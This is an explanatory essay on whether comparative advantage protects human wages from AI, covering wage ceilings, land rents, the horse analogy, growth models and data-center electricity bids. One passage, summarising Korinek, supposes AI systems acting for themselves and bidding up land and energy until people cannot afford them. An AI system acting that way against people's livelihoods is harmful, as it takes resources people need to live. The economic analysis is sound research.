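# Resource competition between AI and humans as a rebuttal to comparative advantage

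## What comparative advantage promises and what it leaves out

Comparative advantage, a concept the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817, explains why two countries can both gain from trade even when one makes everything more efficiently than the other. Some economists now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that people will keep paid work even if machines outdo them at every task, because it will be most profitable to use the machines for the tasks where they are worth most. One rebuttal is that people need land and energy to live, and AI needs them to run. If AI's owners will pay more for these resources than people can, a person may have a job and still not earn enough to live on.

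A producer has an *absolute advantage* in a task if it gets more output than another producer from the same time or inputs. The *opportunity cost* of a task is the value of the best alternative the producer gives up to do it. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a task if it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if the other producer has an absolute advantage in it. *Upkeep* means the resources that keep a worker, animal or machine alive or running, and a *subsistence wage* is one that just covers a person's upkeep. The simplest models of trade leave out upkeep, and much of the dispute comes from adding it.

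### The case for human jobs

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith illustrates comparative advantage with a doctor. In his example, one gigaflop of compute (the processing capacity of the chips on which AI runs) can produce $1,000 of value by handling a one-hour appointment, five times the $200 a human doctor produces in the same hour. The same gigaflop could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment loses $1,000 on balance. If the AI sees the patient, the two together produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can make outside medicine, which Smith takes to be much less than $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200, so the human still gets the medical job.

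Smith thinks cheaper and more plentiful AI does not change this. More AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the opportunity cost of wasting AI on minor tasks rises. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut. He presents all this as possible, perhaps likely, provided there is a "producer-specific constraint", a limit on only one kind of producer. A shortage of chips, for example, limits AI but not people. The $200 is the value of what the doctor produces, so it is the most that anyone in the example would pay her. The example does not show what she earns, or what her rent and groceries cost.

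Josh Hendrickson, who writes for the economics newsletter Economic Forces, restated the argument in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (November 2026). He begins with two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, so she gives up 2 carrots for each banana. Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, so he gives up 4. A new technology then makes Adam ten times as productive at both, so he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He now outproduces Betty in both crops, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas. Raising Adam's productivity in both crops by the same factor, however large, doesn't change who has the comparative advantage in each.

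For firms choosing between workers and AI he gives a rule. Let *w* be the wage, *c* the price of a unit of compute, and *L(j)* and *A(j)* the productivity of workers and of AI at task *j*. A firm gives the task to people when

*w* / *L(j)* < *c* / *A(j)*.

As AI improves, firms want more compute and less labor. Wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Hendrickson argues that this is why rising AI productivity alone cannot eliminate human work, and he is right about that limited claim.

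But the same inequality, rearranged, puts a ceiling on the wage: *w* must be less than *c* × *L(j)* / *A(j)*. Suppose that at the task where people compare best with AI, a unit of compute does 1,000 times as much as an hour of human work and costs $1,000. Nobody will then pay a person more than $1 an hour. The ceiling will fall unless the price of compute rises as fast as AI improves. To live from work, a person needs a wage that at least covers their upkeep, and that may be more than the ceiling allows.

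Hendrickson himself raises the worry that falling pay could leave people struggling to support themselves. He concedes that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone lives at subsistence. Comparative advantage leaves this problem open, so he looks for the answer in whether firms do better by investing in automation or in new tasks that need people. The resource rebuttal adds that the cost of living may rise as pay falls.

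### The rebuttal, step by step

1. Trade guarantees a best use for human labor. Whatever AI can do, there is some task at which people give up least by comparison, and total output is highest when they do that task.
2. It sets no minimum for the pay. Charles Dillon has the plainest version of this, in *On comparative advantage and AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here AI that can replace human workers in every task). "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat," runs one of his headings. The wage at which the labor market clears need not buy what a person needs.
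3. People need inputs that AI also uses. Homes and farms take up land and energy, and so do data centers.
4. AI's owners can bid up those inputs. If a field earns more under a data center than under wheat, the wheat has to become dearer or the field changes hands.
5. Upkeep can then exceed the wage. This can happen even if the wage, counted in dollars, has not fallen at all.

Smith disputes little of this logic. He wrote in 2024 that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford "fuel, electricity, manufactured goods, or even food", and in his 2026 foreword he calls the loss of land and energy to AI the real economic danger. He disagrees with the pessimists about whether chips will run short before energy does, which depends on industry rather than trade theory.

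The theory seems to promise more because Ricardo compares trading with self-sufficiency, according to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post by the pseudonymous Sherrinford. A country that would do worse by trading can decline, and so can Betty. She can grow 10 carrots on her own, so she will not sell a banana for less than 2 carrots, and her 5 bananas will always bring in at least 10. If 10 carrots keep her alive, trade cannot starve her. But that protection comes from her plot of land. If she rents the plot and Adam offers her landlord more for it, she loses the fallback, and we can no longer use the comparison with self-sufficiency to predict how she will fare. Most wage earners today also have no plot to fall back on.

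Sherrinford was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligent AI and who illustrates the point about land with the European settlement of America. Ricardo's law did not lead the settlers to trade with Native Americans and leave them their territory: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." Sherrinford accepts the history but disagrees that it shows a failure of Ricardo's law, because the law assumes that both sides own themselves and can refuse to trade, whereas the settlers took the land by force. Bidding up the price of an input is a different mechanism, since it works through ordinary purchases rather than force.

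A commenter called Vladimir gave a small model of that mechanism under a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2010). He imagined an island of farmers and fishermen where everyone needs one loaf and one fish a day. Each farmer produces two loaves and each fisherman catches two fish, so they trade one for one and everyone has enough. Then the fishermen meet a larger island with better farmland, whose people offer two loaves for a fish. A local farmer who keeps one loaf can now buy only half a fish with the other, so he starves even though he is as productive as before and total wealth has risen.

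Another commenter, Nick C., replied that the fishermen would hire the farmers. A farmer who catches two fish from a borrowed boat can keep one and give the other to the boat's owner. The owner sells that fish for two loaves and pays the farmer one as wages, gaining a loaf for almost no effort. It's a good reply and shows how easily a toy model can mislead, but it works only if there is a spare boat and the farmer is worth having aboard. If the newcomers had brought a machine that fished better than the farmer and cost less to run, the owner would have used it instead.

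### What happened to the horses

Vladimir opened that thread by asking why comparative advantage had not saved the horse. The economist Tyler Cowen asked the same question in December 2012 in a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* He asked where exactly the model fails and left the question to his readers. The comparison goes back at least to 1966, when the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the horse to illustrate what he thought technology would do to workers.

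His forecast has not come true for people so far, and for a long time it would have been wrong about horses too. The economist Tim H recounts their history in *Learning more from horse employment history*. A horse on a towpath could pull about fifty times the load it could cart by road, but the English canals did not reduce overall demand for horses, because freight grew. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. Even so, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because horses were needed to haul goods and passengers to and from the stations. The internal combustion engine, which could eventually do nearly all of a horse's jobs, ended this growth. By 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak.

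Tim H uses arithmetic to show why having a comparative advantage did not help the horse. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. Suppose a farmer has one of each, three acres to plow that day, and a market for any hauling he can do in the remaining time. If he uses only the tractor, it plows for three-fifths of the day and hauls 20 ton-miles in the rest. If the horse also hauls, the total is 25. If the horse plows one of the acres instead, the tractor has time to haul 30. The horse is therefore best used for plowing, which adds 10 ton-miles a day to what the tractor could haul without it.

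Whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on the price of 10 ton-miles of hauling. At 30 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $3 a day, and if its upkeep is $2 a day, the farmer keeps it. If competition among tractors pushes the rate down to 15 cents, the horse brings in only $1.50 and the farmer gets rid of it. The horse's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the tractor became ten times better at both jobs, because the tractor would still give up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre. Comparative advantage determines how much hauling the horse's work is worth, but not whether that is enough to cover the hay, stabling and farmer's time that the horse needs.

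The example of the horse supports the rebuttal by showing that upkeep can exceed earnings, but it does not show that a rival will bid up the price of the weaker party's food. According to Tim H, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, as tractors spread. The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001) explain why in *Reshaping the Landscape*. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and only 5 million in 1960, and they used the land this freed to grow crops for people. The tractor almost surely pushed crop prices down, since it ran on fuel and did not compete with the horse for food.

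Smith is aware of this, and argues that the scarce inputs were instead urban land for stables and the human time that horses need. The figures support his point about human time. Olmstead and Rhode report an official estimate that, compared with 1917–1921, tractors in 1944 saved American farmers 940 million hours a year of field work and 760 million hours of caring for draft animals. Urban land can explain only part of the decline. The number of horses off farms fell early, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, but farms held 26.7 million horses and mules at their peak in 1918.

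When readers raised the problem of cheap hay, Tim H granted that it weakens the horse analogy, but suggested that the costs of shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time had not fallen. He also recognized that AI might reduce the cost of far more of what a person needs than the tractor did for a horse. Pessimists would then need a further argument to show that wages fall faster than the cost of living.

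### Whether people are different

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok 2025) offers the fullest reply to the horse analogy. Maxwell Tabarrok had argued earlier that AGI would not make human labor worthless, and critics such as Matthew Barnett had answered that wages might still fall below subsistence. Tabarrok replies that people will own the AI and spend the proceeds on one another's work, and that people can do things horses could not.

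He argues first that people are imperfect substitutes for AI, while horses were close to perfect substitutes for engines. He calls two inputs perfect substitutes if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task, so an AI that replaces ten programmers would also have to replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes. Economists put the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled labor, which measures how readily employers can swap one for the other, at just under 2. For perfect substitutes, it would be infinite. When substitutes are imperfect, more AI raises the physical output that an extra person adds.

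Imperfect substitution is a weaker defense against the horse's fate than it looks. In Tim H's example, a tractor is five times as good as a horse at plowing and ten times as good at hauling. That makes the two imperfect substitutes by Tabarrok's definition, yet the farmer may still get rid of the horse. Real tractors were imperfect substitutes too. Olmstead and Rhode describe early gasoline tractors as useful for plowing but unable to cultivate growing crops. The first model that could cultivate row crops came out in 1924, and general-purpose tractors of that kind made up 85% of sales by 1940. That year, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Being hard to replace kept horses in use for a few more decades, until engineers built tractors that could do the work earlier ones couldn't. Tabarrok also allows that wages can fall while physical output per person rises, if AI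 makes the things people produce cheap enough.

His other reply, that people can use technology but horses can't drive tractors, is better. Farmers still earn a living although food has become far cheaper, because each farmer now produces much more. Technology did help horses in some cases, such as canals, but a horse could not learn a new trade or pick up a new tool, and people do both constantly.

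Better machines help workers only while a person using a machine produces enough more than the machine would alone. In Tim H's toy model, investors divide their money between equipment that assists workers and equipment that replaces them. If the first kind improves fast enough relative to the second, people stay employed above subsistence indefinitely. If it keeps improving by 1–2% a year while full automation accelerates to 10% or more, human labor eventually becomes obsolete. Tabarrok's evidence comes from a period when nearly every new machine still needed an operator, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that don't. He also says that his argument is not a mathematical deduction.

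In *You are not a horse* (2026), a more recent answer to the analogy, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that demand for human labor would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes to services such as elder care and live performance, where at least 30% of spending goes to human labor. Workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). Albrecht adds, correctly, that a small share of a much larger economy can be worth more than a large share of today's. If labor's share started at 60%, total pay would return to its original level once the economy had grown about thirteenfold. But this calculation assumes that a dollar of pay still buys as much food, housing and energy as before, which the rebuttal denies.

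## How competition for fixed inputs lowers what a wage buys

Economists have modeled how AI could change what pay will buy, and Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, offer one of the simplest versions. Output *Y* depends on capital *K*, human labor *H* and machine labor *M*:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

The formula adds *H* to *M*, so people and machines are perfect substitutes, which is the assumption Tabarrok disputes. Doubling every input doubles output. As in a competitive market, each input earns its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of it.

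### More labor, with and without more land

If the amount of capital stays the same, more machine labor lowers wages because each worker, human or machine, has less capital to work with. Korinek and Stiglitz show that the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. An extra machine earns exactly what it adds to output, so the capital owners' gain must come out of the existing workers' pay.

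For example, let output be the square root of capital times labor, and let 100 people work with 100 units of capital. They produce 100 units of output, half of which goes to the people and half to the owners of capital. If 300 units of machine labor are added, output doubles to 200, but the owners of capital get 100, the owners of the machines get 75, and the people get 25, half of what they earned before.

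Wages recover if capital catches up. With 400 units of capital, output is 400 and the people earn 50 again, as they did before AI. Their share of output has fallen from a half to an eighth, and it will keep falling toward zero as machines and capital multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz think this falling share would not be too bad for workers who care only about their absolute income. They also cite research suggesting that capital can take decades to adjust.

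Wages can recover fully only if investment can multiply everything production needs. Land is a *fixed input*, one that investment cannot multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that if production needs land, land eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and landowners collect the gains as *rent*, the payment for using a fixed input. Workers can also lose as consumers, because they would need somewhere to live even if production needed no land and wages held up. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a city where rich owners take the homes near the center and workers move to the edge and spend longer commuting.

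### How much land a wage rents

Matthew Barnett puts land into the formula explicitly. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, writes

*Y* = *A* *L*^a *K*^b *W*^c, with a + b + c = 1.

*L* is all labor, human and machine, *W* is land, and *A* is productivity, the general level of technology. In this kind of formula, each exponent equals its input's share of income. Let labor's share be a = 0.6, capital's b = 0.3 and land's c = 0.1.

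Suppose AI multiplies labor by 100 and investors multiply capital by 100 too. The wage would stay the same if land were not in the formula, but because land is fixed, output rises by only 100^0.9, or about 63-fold. Labor still earns 60% of output, but 100 times as much labor shares it, so the wage falls to about 63% of its old level. Land still earns 10% of output, so the rent on an acre rises about 63-fold.

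| | At the start | Labor and capital × 100 | Productivity × 1.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| Wage, in output | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Rent of an acre, in output | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| Land that a wage rents | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A 1.6-fold rise in productivity restores the wage in output, and anything beyond that makes workers better off in most of what they buy. But it raises rents by the same factor. The wage is a*Y*/*L* and the rent of an acre is c*Y*/*W*, so dividing one by the other gives

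wage / rent = (a/c)(*W*/*L*).

Productivity has dropped out, and so has capital. No improvement in *A*, however large, lets a worker rent more land.

This gives a condition for survival. If *n* is the amount of land that grows one person's food, a person can live from a wage only if

(a/c)(*W*/*L*) ≥ *n*.

Suppose there is one acre per worker at the start, and growing one person's food takes half an acre. At first, a wage is enough to rent 6 acres, so the land for food costs a twelfth of the wage. After labor has grown 100-fold, a wage is enough to rent only 0.06 acres, and the land for food costs more than eight times the wage. Even a wage that just covered the land would be too low to buy food, since growing it also takes work and energy.

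Land-saving farming relaxes the condition by lowering *n*. If farmers learn to feed a person from 0.05 acres, 0.06 acres is enough again, at least until labor doubles once more. A general rise in *A* doesn't help in this way, because it increases what every user can bid for an acre.

The same condition can describe people as a group. Their total wages divided by the total rent of all land gives the fraction of the land they could rent. In the example, people end up with 0.6% of all income and land with 10%, so people could rent 6% of the land. This is accounting and doesn't depend on Barnett's formula. It also answers part of the worry about Albrecht's calculation, in which workers always receive at least 4.5% of spending. If land's share is 10%, workers could rent at least 45% of the land, however high rents had risen. For the rebuttal to succeed, people's share of income has to become very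 small compared with land's share, which expensive land alone doesn't guarantee.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI and farms can use the same land. If data centers work just as well in a desert, companies can keep building them for a long time without affecting the price of wheat fields. Barnett is considering a later stage, when AI's owners could use almost any land to run hardware.

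The other is how easily labor can stand in for land. Barnett's formula sets this elasticity of substitution, the measure Tabarrok used for workers with different skills, at exactly 1, so 100 times as much labor cuts the land a wage can rent to a hundredth of what it was. In the standard formula that allows other values, an elasticity of 2 would cut it to a tenth, and 0.5 would cut it to a ten-thousandth. Korinek and Stiglitz note that with any value below 1, land's share of income rises over time, and long-run growth comes to depend on getting more out of each acre.

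### Whose upkeep sets the floor

Without AI, starvation keeps wages from staying below subsistence for long. Barnett writes that for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than technology improved, and wages fell to subsistence. If wages fell further, workers starved, labor became scarcer, and wages rose again.

AGI removes that floor because AI can replace people who drop out of the workforce, so labor does not become scarce. Owners will keep adding AI as long as it earns more than its upkeep, so the wage can fall until it covers only the cost of running an AI. In the land example, an AI needs a hundredth of an acre, so owners would keep adding copies long after the wage was too low to feed a person.

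Barnett thinks an AI's upkeep, which he measures in energy, could end up far below a person's. People did not evolve to do office work, and they get tired, lose concentration and forget things. An AI without these limits would do more work per unit of energy, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain.

Korinek had earlier described this as a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population growth strains the food supply. In Korinek's account, which he and Stiglitz summarize, people and AI systems both produce goods and use up goods to make more of their own kind. AI is improving at both. The resources needed to raise a child change slowly, while the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

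At first, the competition would look good for people, because AI would mostly need materials such as silicon that people have little use for, and there would be large gains from trade. But as AI multiplied, it would bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people could not afford them. Even without a famine, the human population could then shrink if enough people decided that, at those prices, they could not give children the space and education they wanted.

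This story assumes that AI systems act for themselves and that people don't own them. Competition is also only one possibility. *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek 2018) compares how many people and machines an economy can support. Machines with low productivity compete with people for resources, but at higher productivity they become "symbiotic for humans".

### Barnett's odds

In January 2025 Barnett guessed that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Wages that low would not necessarily mean starvation, since people might live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

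The nearer danger comes mainly from a shortage of capital. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railroad network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. AI workers could therefore multiply much faster than the factories and roads they need, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's case where capital is fixed. Barnett puts the odds at only 1 in 3 because AI would also speed up construction and invention, laws might protect some jobs, and some customers might prefer to hire people.

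Over the longer run he expects invention to slow, leaving nothing to offset the pressure from land and energy. Technology can't improve at a constant rate forever, since productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

That is surely right, but it's weak support for odds of 2 in 3 by 2125. A limit that becomes obvious over 30,000 years is little evidence about the next 100, and Barnett himself believes technology is still far from its limits. With land's share at 10%, productivity needs to grow only about a tenth as fast as labor and capital to keep the wage, measured in output, from falling. If labor and capital grew 30% a year, productivity growth of about 3% would be enough. The land condition gives better grounds for worry within a century, because general productivity growth doesn't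 help there at all.

### Faster invention and work that only people do

Wages hold up better if humans keep doing some of the work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines take over harder tasks. The tasks complement one another, so more machine output makes human work more valuable.

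Automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, while investment raises them by adding capital that makes those tasks worth more. Wages depend on which happens faster. They can rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain for people, but if there is a limit to how hard human tasks get, wages collapse as machines approach it. In a simulation where machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines take only five years, wages collapse after about three.

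Korinek and Suh then add a fixed input, such as minerals, to a scenario where machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Without the fixed input, wages grow indefinitely. When it has the same 10% share as land in the example above, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, workers are no longer scarce, and each earns only as much as a unit of capital.

The fixed supply of minerals lowers wages by discouraging investment. As capital accumulates, each new unit earns less because there are no more minerals to use with it, until nobody wants to add more. Automation continues regardless, so people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks without the new capital that used to raise their pay.

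This result holds only if the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero. Society might prevent that by reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". In a simulation without a fixed input, holding back automation in this way keeps wages growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

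Faster invention can also raise wages. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, technology improves so quickly that output and wages approach infinity in finite time. But this version of their model has no fixed input. They expect fixed inputs to eventually hold back both production and research, and they leave it to others to model automated research and fixed inputs together. By the land formula, even with explosive productivity growth, a worker's wage would be enough to rent no more land than before.

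In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a newer model from Google DeepMind to question whether people and AI are interchangeable. In one example, coders earn 1.49 each when they work only with other coders and 4.13 when writers join their firms, because each group makes up for the other's weakness. Teams of people with complementary skills can outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person. But firms can copy an AI's skill for the price of the compute, which removes the premium people earn for scarce skills.

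### A wage equal to the compute it saves

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks where wages end up if AGI exists and compute keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with food and energy production. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary. Restrepo shows that compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If AI did only some of these kinds and people did the rest, as Ricardo's theory might suggest, the AI part would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size and limited the growth of the whole economy.

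From then on, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. If it would take 5 units of compute to replace an hour of someone's work, their hourly wage tends toward the price of 5 units. Many workers therefore earn about the maximum that Hendrickson's inequality allows. People who are most useful in supplementary work that AI doesn't do earn less than the price of the compute needed to replace them, because firms would automate their work if it paid more.

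Restrepo finds that total wages are higher than they were before AGI, even though labor's share of income goes to zero. To prove it, he imagines sending a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before AGI. If their work were worth more there than outside, a competitive economy would already have sent them, so their wages outside must be at least as high as before.

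But the zone needs land and energy. Restrepo concedes that if production depends on other finite resources, "the logic breaks down", because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Betty had the same problem when she rented her plot. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), points out that his results hold only if AI replaces materials, space and energy as well as labor. It considers the benefit to workers "much less assured", partly because wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

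Whether the wage in Restrepo's model covers a person's upkeep depends on how much compute it takes to replace them. Suppose energy is the main scarce input, and a machine that replaces a worker draws 1 kilowatt. The worker's wage will tend toward the cost of that kilowatt plus the cost of renting the hardware. If the hardware is cheap and the worker's food, heating and housing take 3 kilowatts to provide, the wage is too low to live on, however rich the economy becomes. If the machine draws 10 kilowatts, the worker can live well. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to replace a person, which lowers the wage. Restrepo assumes that this compute requirement settles above zero, but nothing in the model keeps it high enough for the wage to cover a person's needs.

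In his model, the price of compute also doesn't fall to zero, because compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. If the model included a fixed amount of land, adding compute would lower the price of compute until it just covered upkeep, the floor Barnett describes.

Physical work may take much longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that machines need far more computation for things people find easy, such as handling objects, than for things people find hard, such as logic. In Bara's formula, if machines can never do some essential physical task, labor keeps a constant share of income no matter how much compute there is.

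If physical work is merely expensive to automate, the protection is temporary. In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years, when labor's share falls to 50%, and physical work after about 92 years, when it falls to zero. The dates mean little because the example has the equivalent of only 500,000 full-time workers, and its figure for a year's computing is the one Bara gives elsewhere for the world's capacity per second.

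A task that machines could never do would also protect people against high rents. Suppose such work always earned 30% of total income and land earned 10%. People's wages would then be enough to rent all the land three times over, no matter how many machines were bidding for it.

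## Whether chips, energy, land or capital limit AI

How soon machines could outbid people in this way depends on what limits the number of machines. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith expects the limit to be chips, which people don't need, rather than energy. He concedes that if owners could get more AI just by buying more energy, which people do need, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more machines.

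He gives two similar cases in which, as he tells it, markets sent local resources to richer people far away. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. He also cites the view that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

### Rock's law and the cost of compute

Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that chips will stay scarce. Energy prices have changed little while factory costs have risen, so he infers that the bottlenecks in chipmaking are inputs that people don't consume, rather than energy.

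But Rock's law is about the price of a factory, so it is compatible with compute getting cheaper indefinitely. A factory that costs twice as much can produce far more than twice the computing power. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, the rate Korinek used, compute per dollar quadruples in the time it takes a factory's cost to double. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a steep fall in recent years in the cost of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs.

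The technology writer Steve Newman emailed Smith a related objection in March 2024. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman asked why owners wouldn't put every spare resource into building chip factories, since these would soon pay for themselves. He added that companies could keep building the previous kind of factory if the newest kind became too expensive, and Smith agreed. Smith said he didn't know whether owners would eventually put everything into turning energy into compute, because that depends on technology. So he doesn't claim that the shortage must last. His fallback is for governments to cap the energy that data centers use.

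An Econlib article from May 2026 suggests that physics might keep compute scarce. The gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometers apart and a carbon atom is about 0.34 nanometers wide, so the article concludes that there is room for a 140-fold improvement in density. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and density on a flat chip depends on area, so the same figures leave room for a nearly 20,000-fold improvement. Companies can also add compute by making more chips of the current kind.

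Events in 2026 partly support Smith's other claim, that AI's opportunity cost rises as AI becomes more plentiful. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose during the year while the price of tokens, the units of text in which companies sell AI's output, plunged. An hour of compute became more expensive even though it could do more.

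That is less comforting for workers, who compete with the chip's output rather than the chip itself. If the price of a chip-hour rises 40% while the chip does twice as much work, each unit of work costs 30% less, and the wage ceiling under Hendrickson's rule falls by the same percentage.

### What a data center could pay for electricity

Chip rental prices also show how much AI companies could bid for energy. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in early December, one index priced an hour of Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip, at $6.62 and another at $8.92. Nvidia rates an eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, so each chip uses about 2 kilowatts including cooling.

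The operator also has to pay for the chip. IntuitionLabs cites a price of $400,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, or about $56,000 per chip. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.28 an hour. Subtracting that leaves $5.34 to $7.64 for 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the operator could pay $2.67 to $3.82 per kilowatt-hour and still break even on the chip. The average American household pays about 18 cents, going by the US Energy Information Administration's figures.

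This overstates the bid, because it leaves out the cost of the building and assumes customers will pay today's price for five years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay under contracts of different lengths. Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts the cost of a data center, including its chips, at about $50 million per megawatt, or $10 million a year over five years. A megawatt running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, which gives the following bids.

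| Contract | Yearly income per megawatt | Left after $10 million for building and chips | Highest bid per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | $40 million | $30 million | $3.42 |
| IREN, three years | over $20 million | over $10 million | over $1.14 |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | about $18.5 million | $8.5 million | $0.97 |
| Nscale average, five years | $13.45 million | $3.45 million | $0.39 |
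| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | nothing | nothing |

Interest lowers these bids further. Repaying $50 million over five years costs $12.2 million a year at 7% and $14.9 million at 15%. The average Nscale contract leaves 14 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity at 7%, which is less than a household pays, and nothing at 15%. An AI company can therefore easily outbid households when customers are desperate for chips, but not necessarily at long-term contract prices. Some of the contract figures also slightly overstate the bids, because they are per megawatt of computing equipment and exclude the power used for cooling.

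The household's 18 cents is also the price it pays, and most families would pay far more to keep a refrigerator running if they had the money.

Even an operator who could pay $3 has no reason to buy more electricity than its chips can use, and 100,000 B200s use about 200 megawatts. The number of chips therefore caps the energy AI takes, and the high rental price goes mostly to those who own or make the chips. If chips became plentiful and electricity scarce, power producers could collect that money instead, and households would have to match the AI operators' bids. Those bids might be lower by then, since a larger supply of AI would push down the price of its work.

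*標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that the research firm 451 Research expects the GPU servers due to ship by the end of 2030 to need more than 60 gigawatts of new data center capacity. Data centers drawing 60 gigawatts constantly would use about 2% of the world's electricity.

### Whether the chip shortage can last

High profits from renting out GPUs encourage companies to end the GPU shortage. At current rental prices, a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

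Construction is already much faster than 451 Research's estimate implies. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 50 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. The forecast is based partly on counts of sites under construction, including 40 campuses with over 24 gigawatts due that year. An investor quoted in the paper expects only about 25 gigawatts.

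Analysts disagree about which input is scarcest. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues think memory and processor chips may become the main constraint in 2027–28, ahead of power and buildings. AEI, a Washington think tank, says electricity has already replaced chips as the limiting input.

Signs of a chip glut appeared in late November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rental price for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11. New restrictions on serving Chinese customers also freed up some chips. The B200 indexes were still higher than three months earlier, so the surplus may be temporary.

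The protection Smith describes is real while chips are short, as they have been for most of 2026. But it would last for decades only if AI faced a constraint that investment couldn't relieve. Rock's law doesn't impose such a constraint, and the chip shortage doesn't seem to be one, because it can turn into a surplus within months.

### Electricity bills so far

Data centers still use a small share of the world's electricity. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the total, and projects about 945 by 2030. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) estimates a higher share for the United States, 4.4% in 2023, and projects 6.7% to 12% in 2028. These figures cover all data centers, not only those that run AI.

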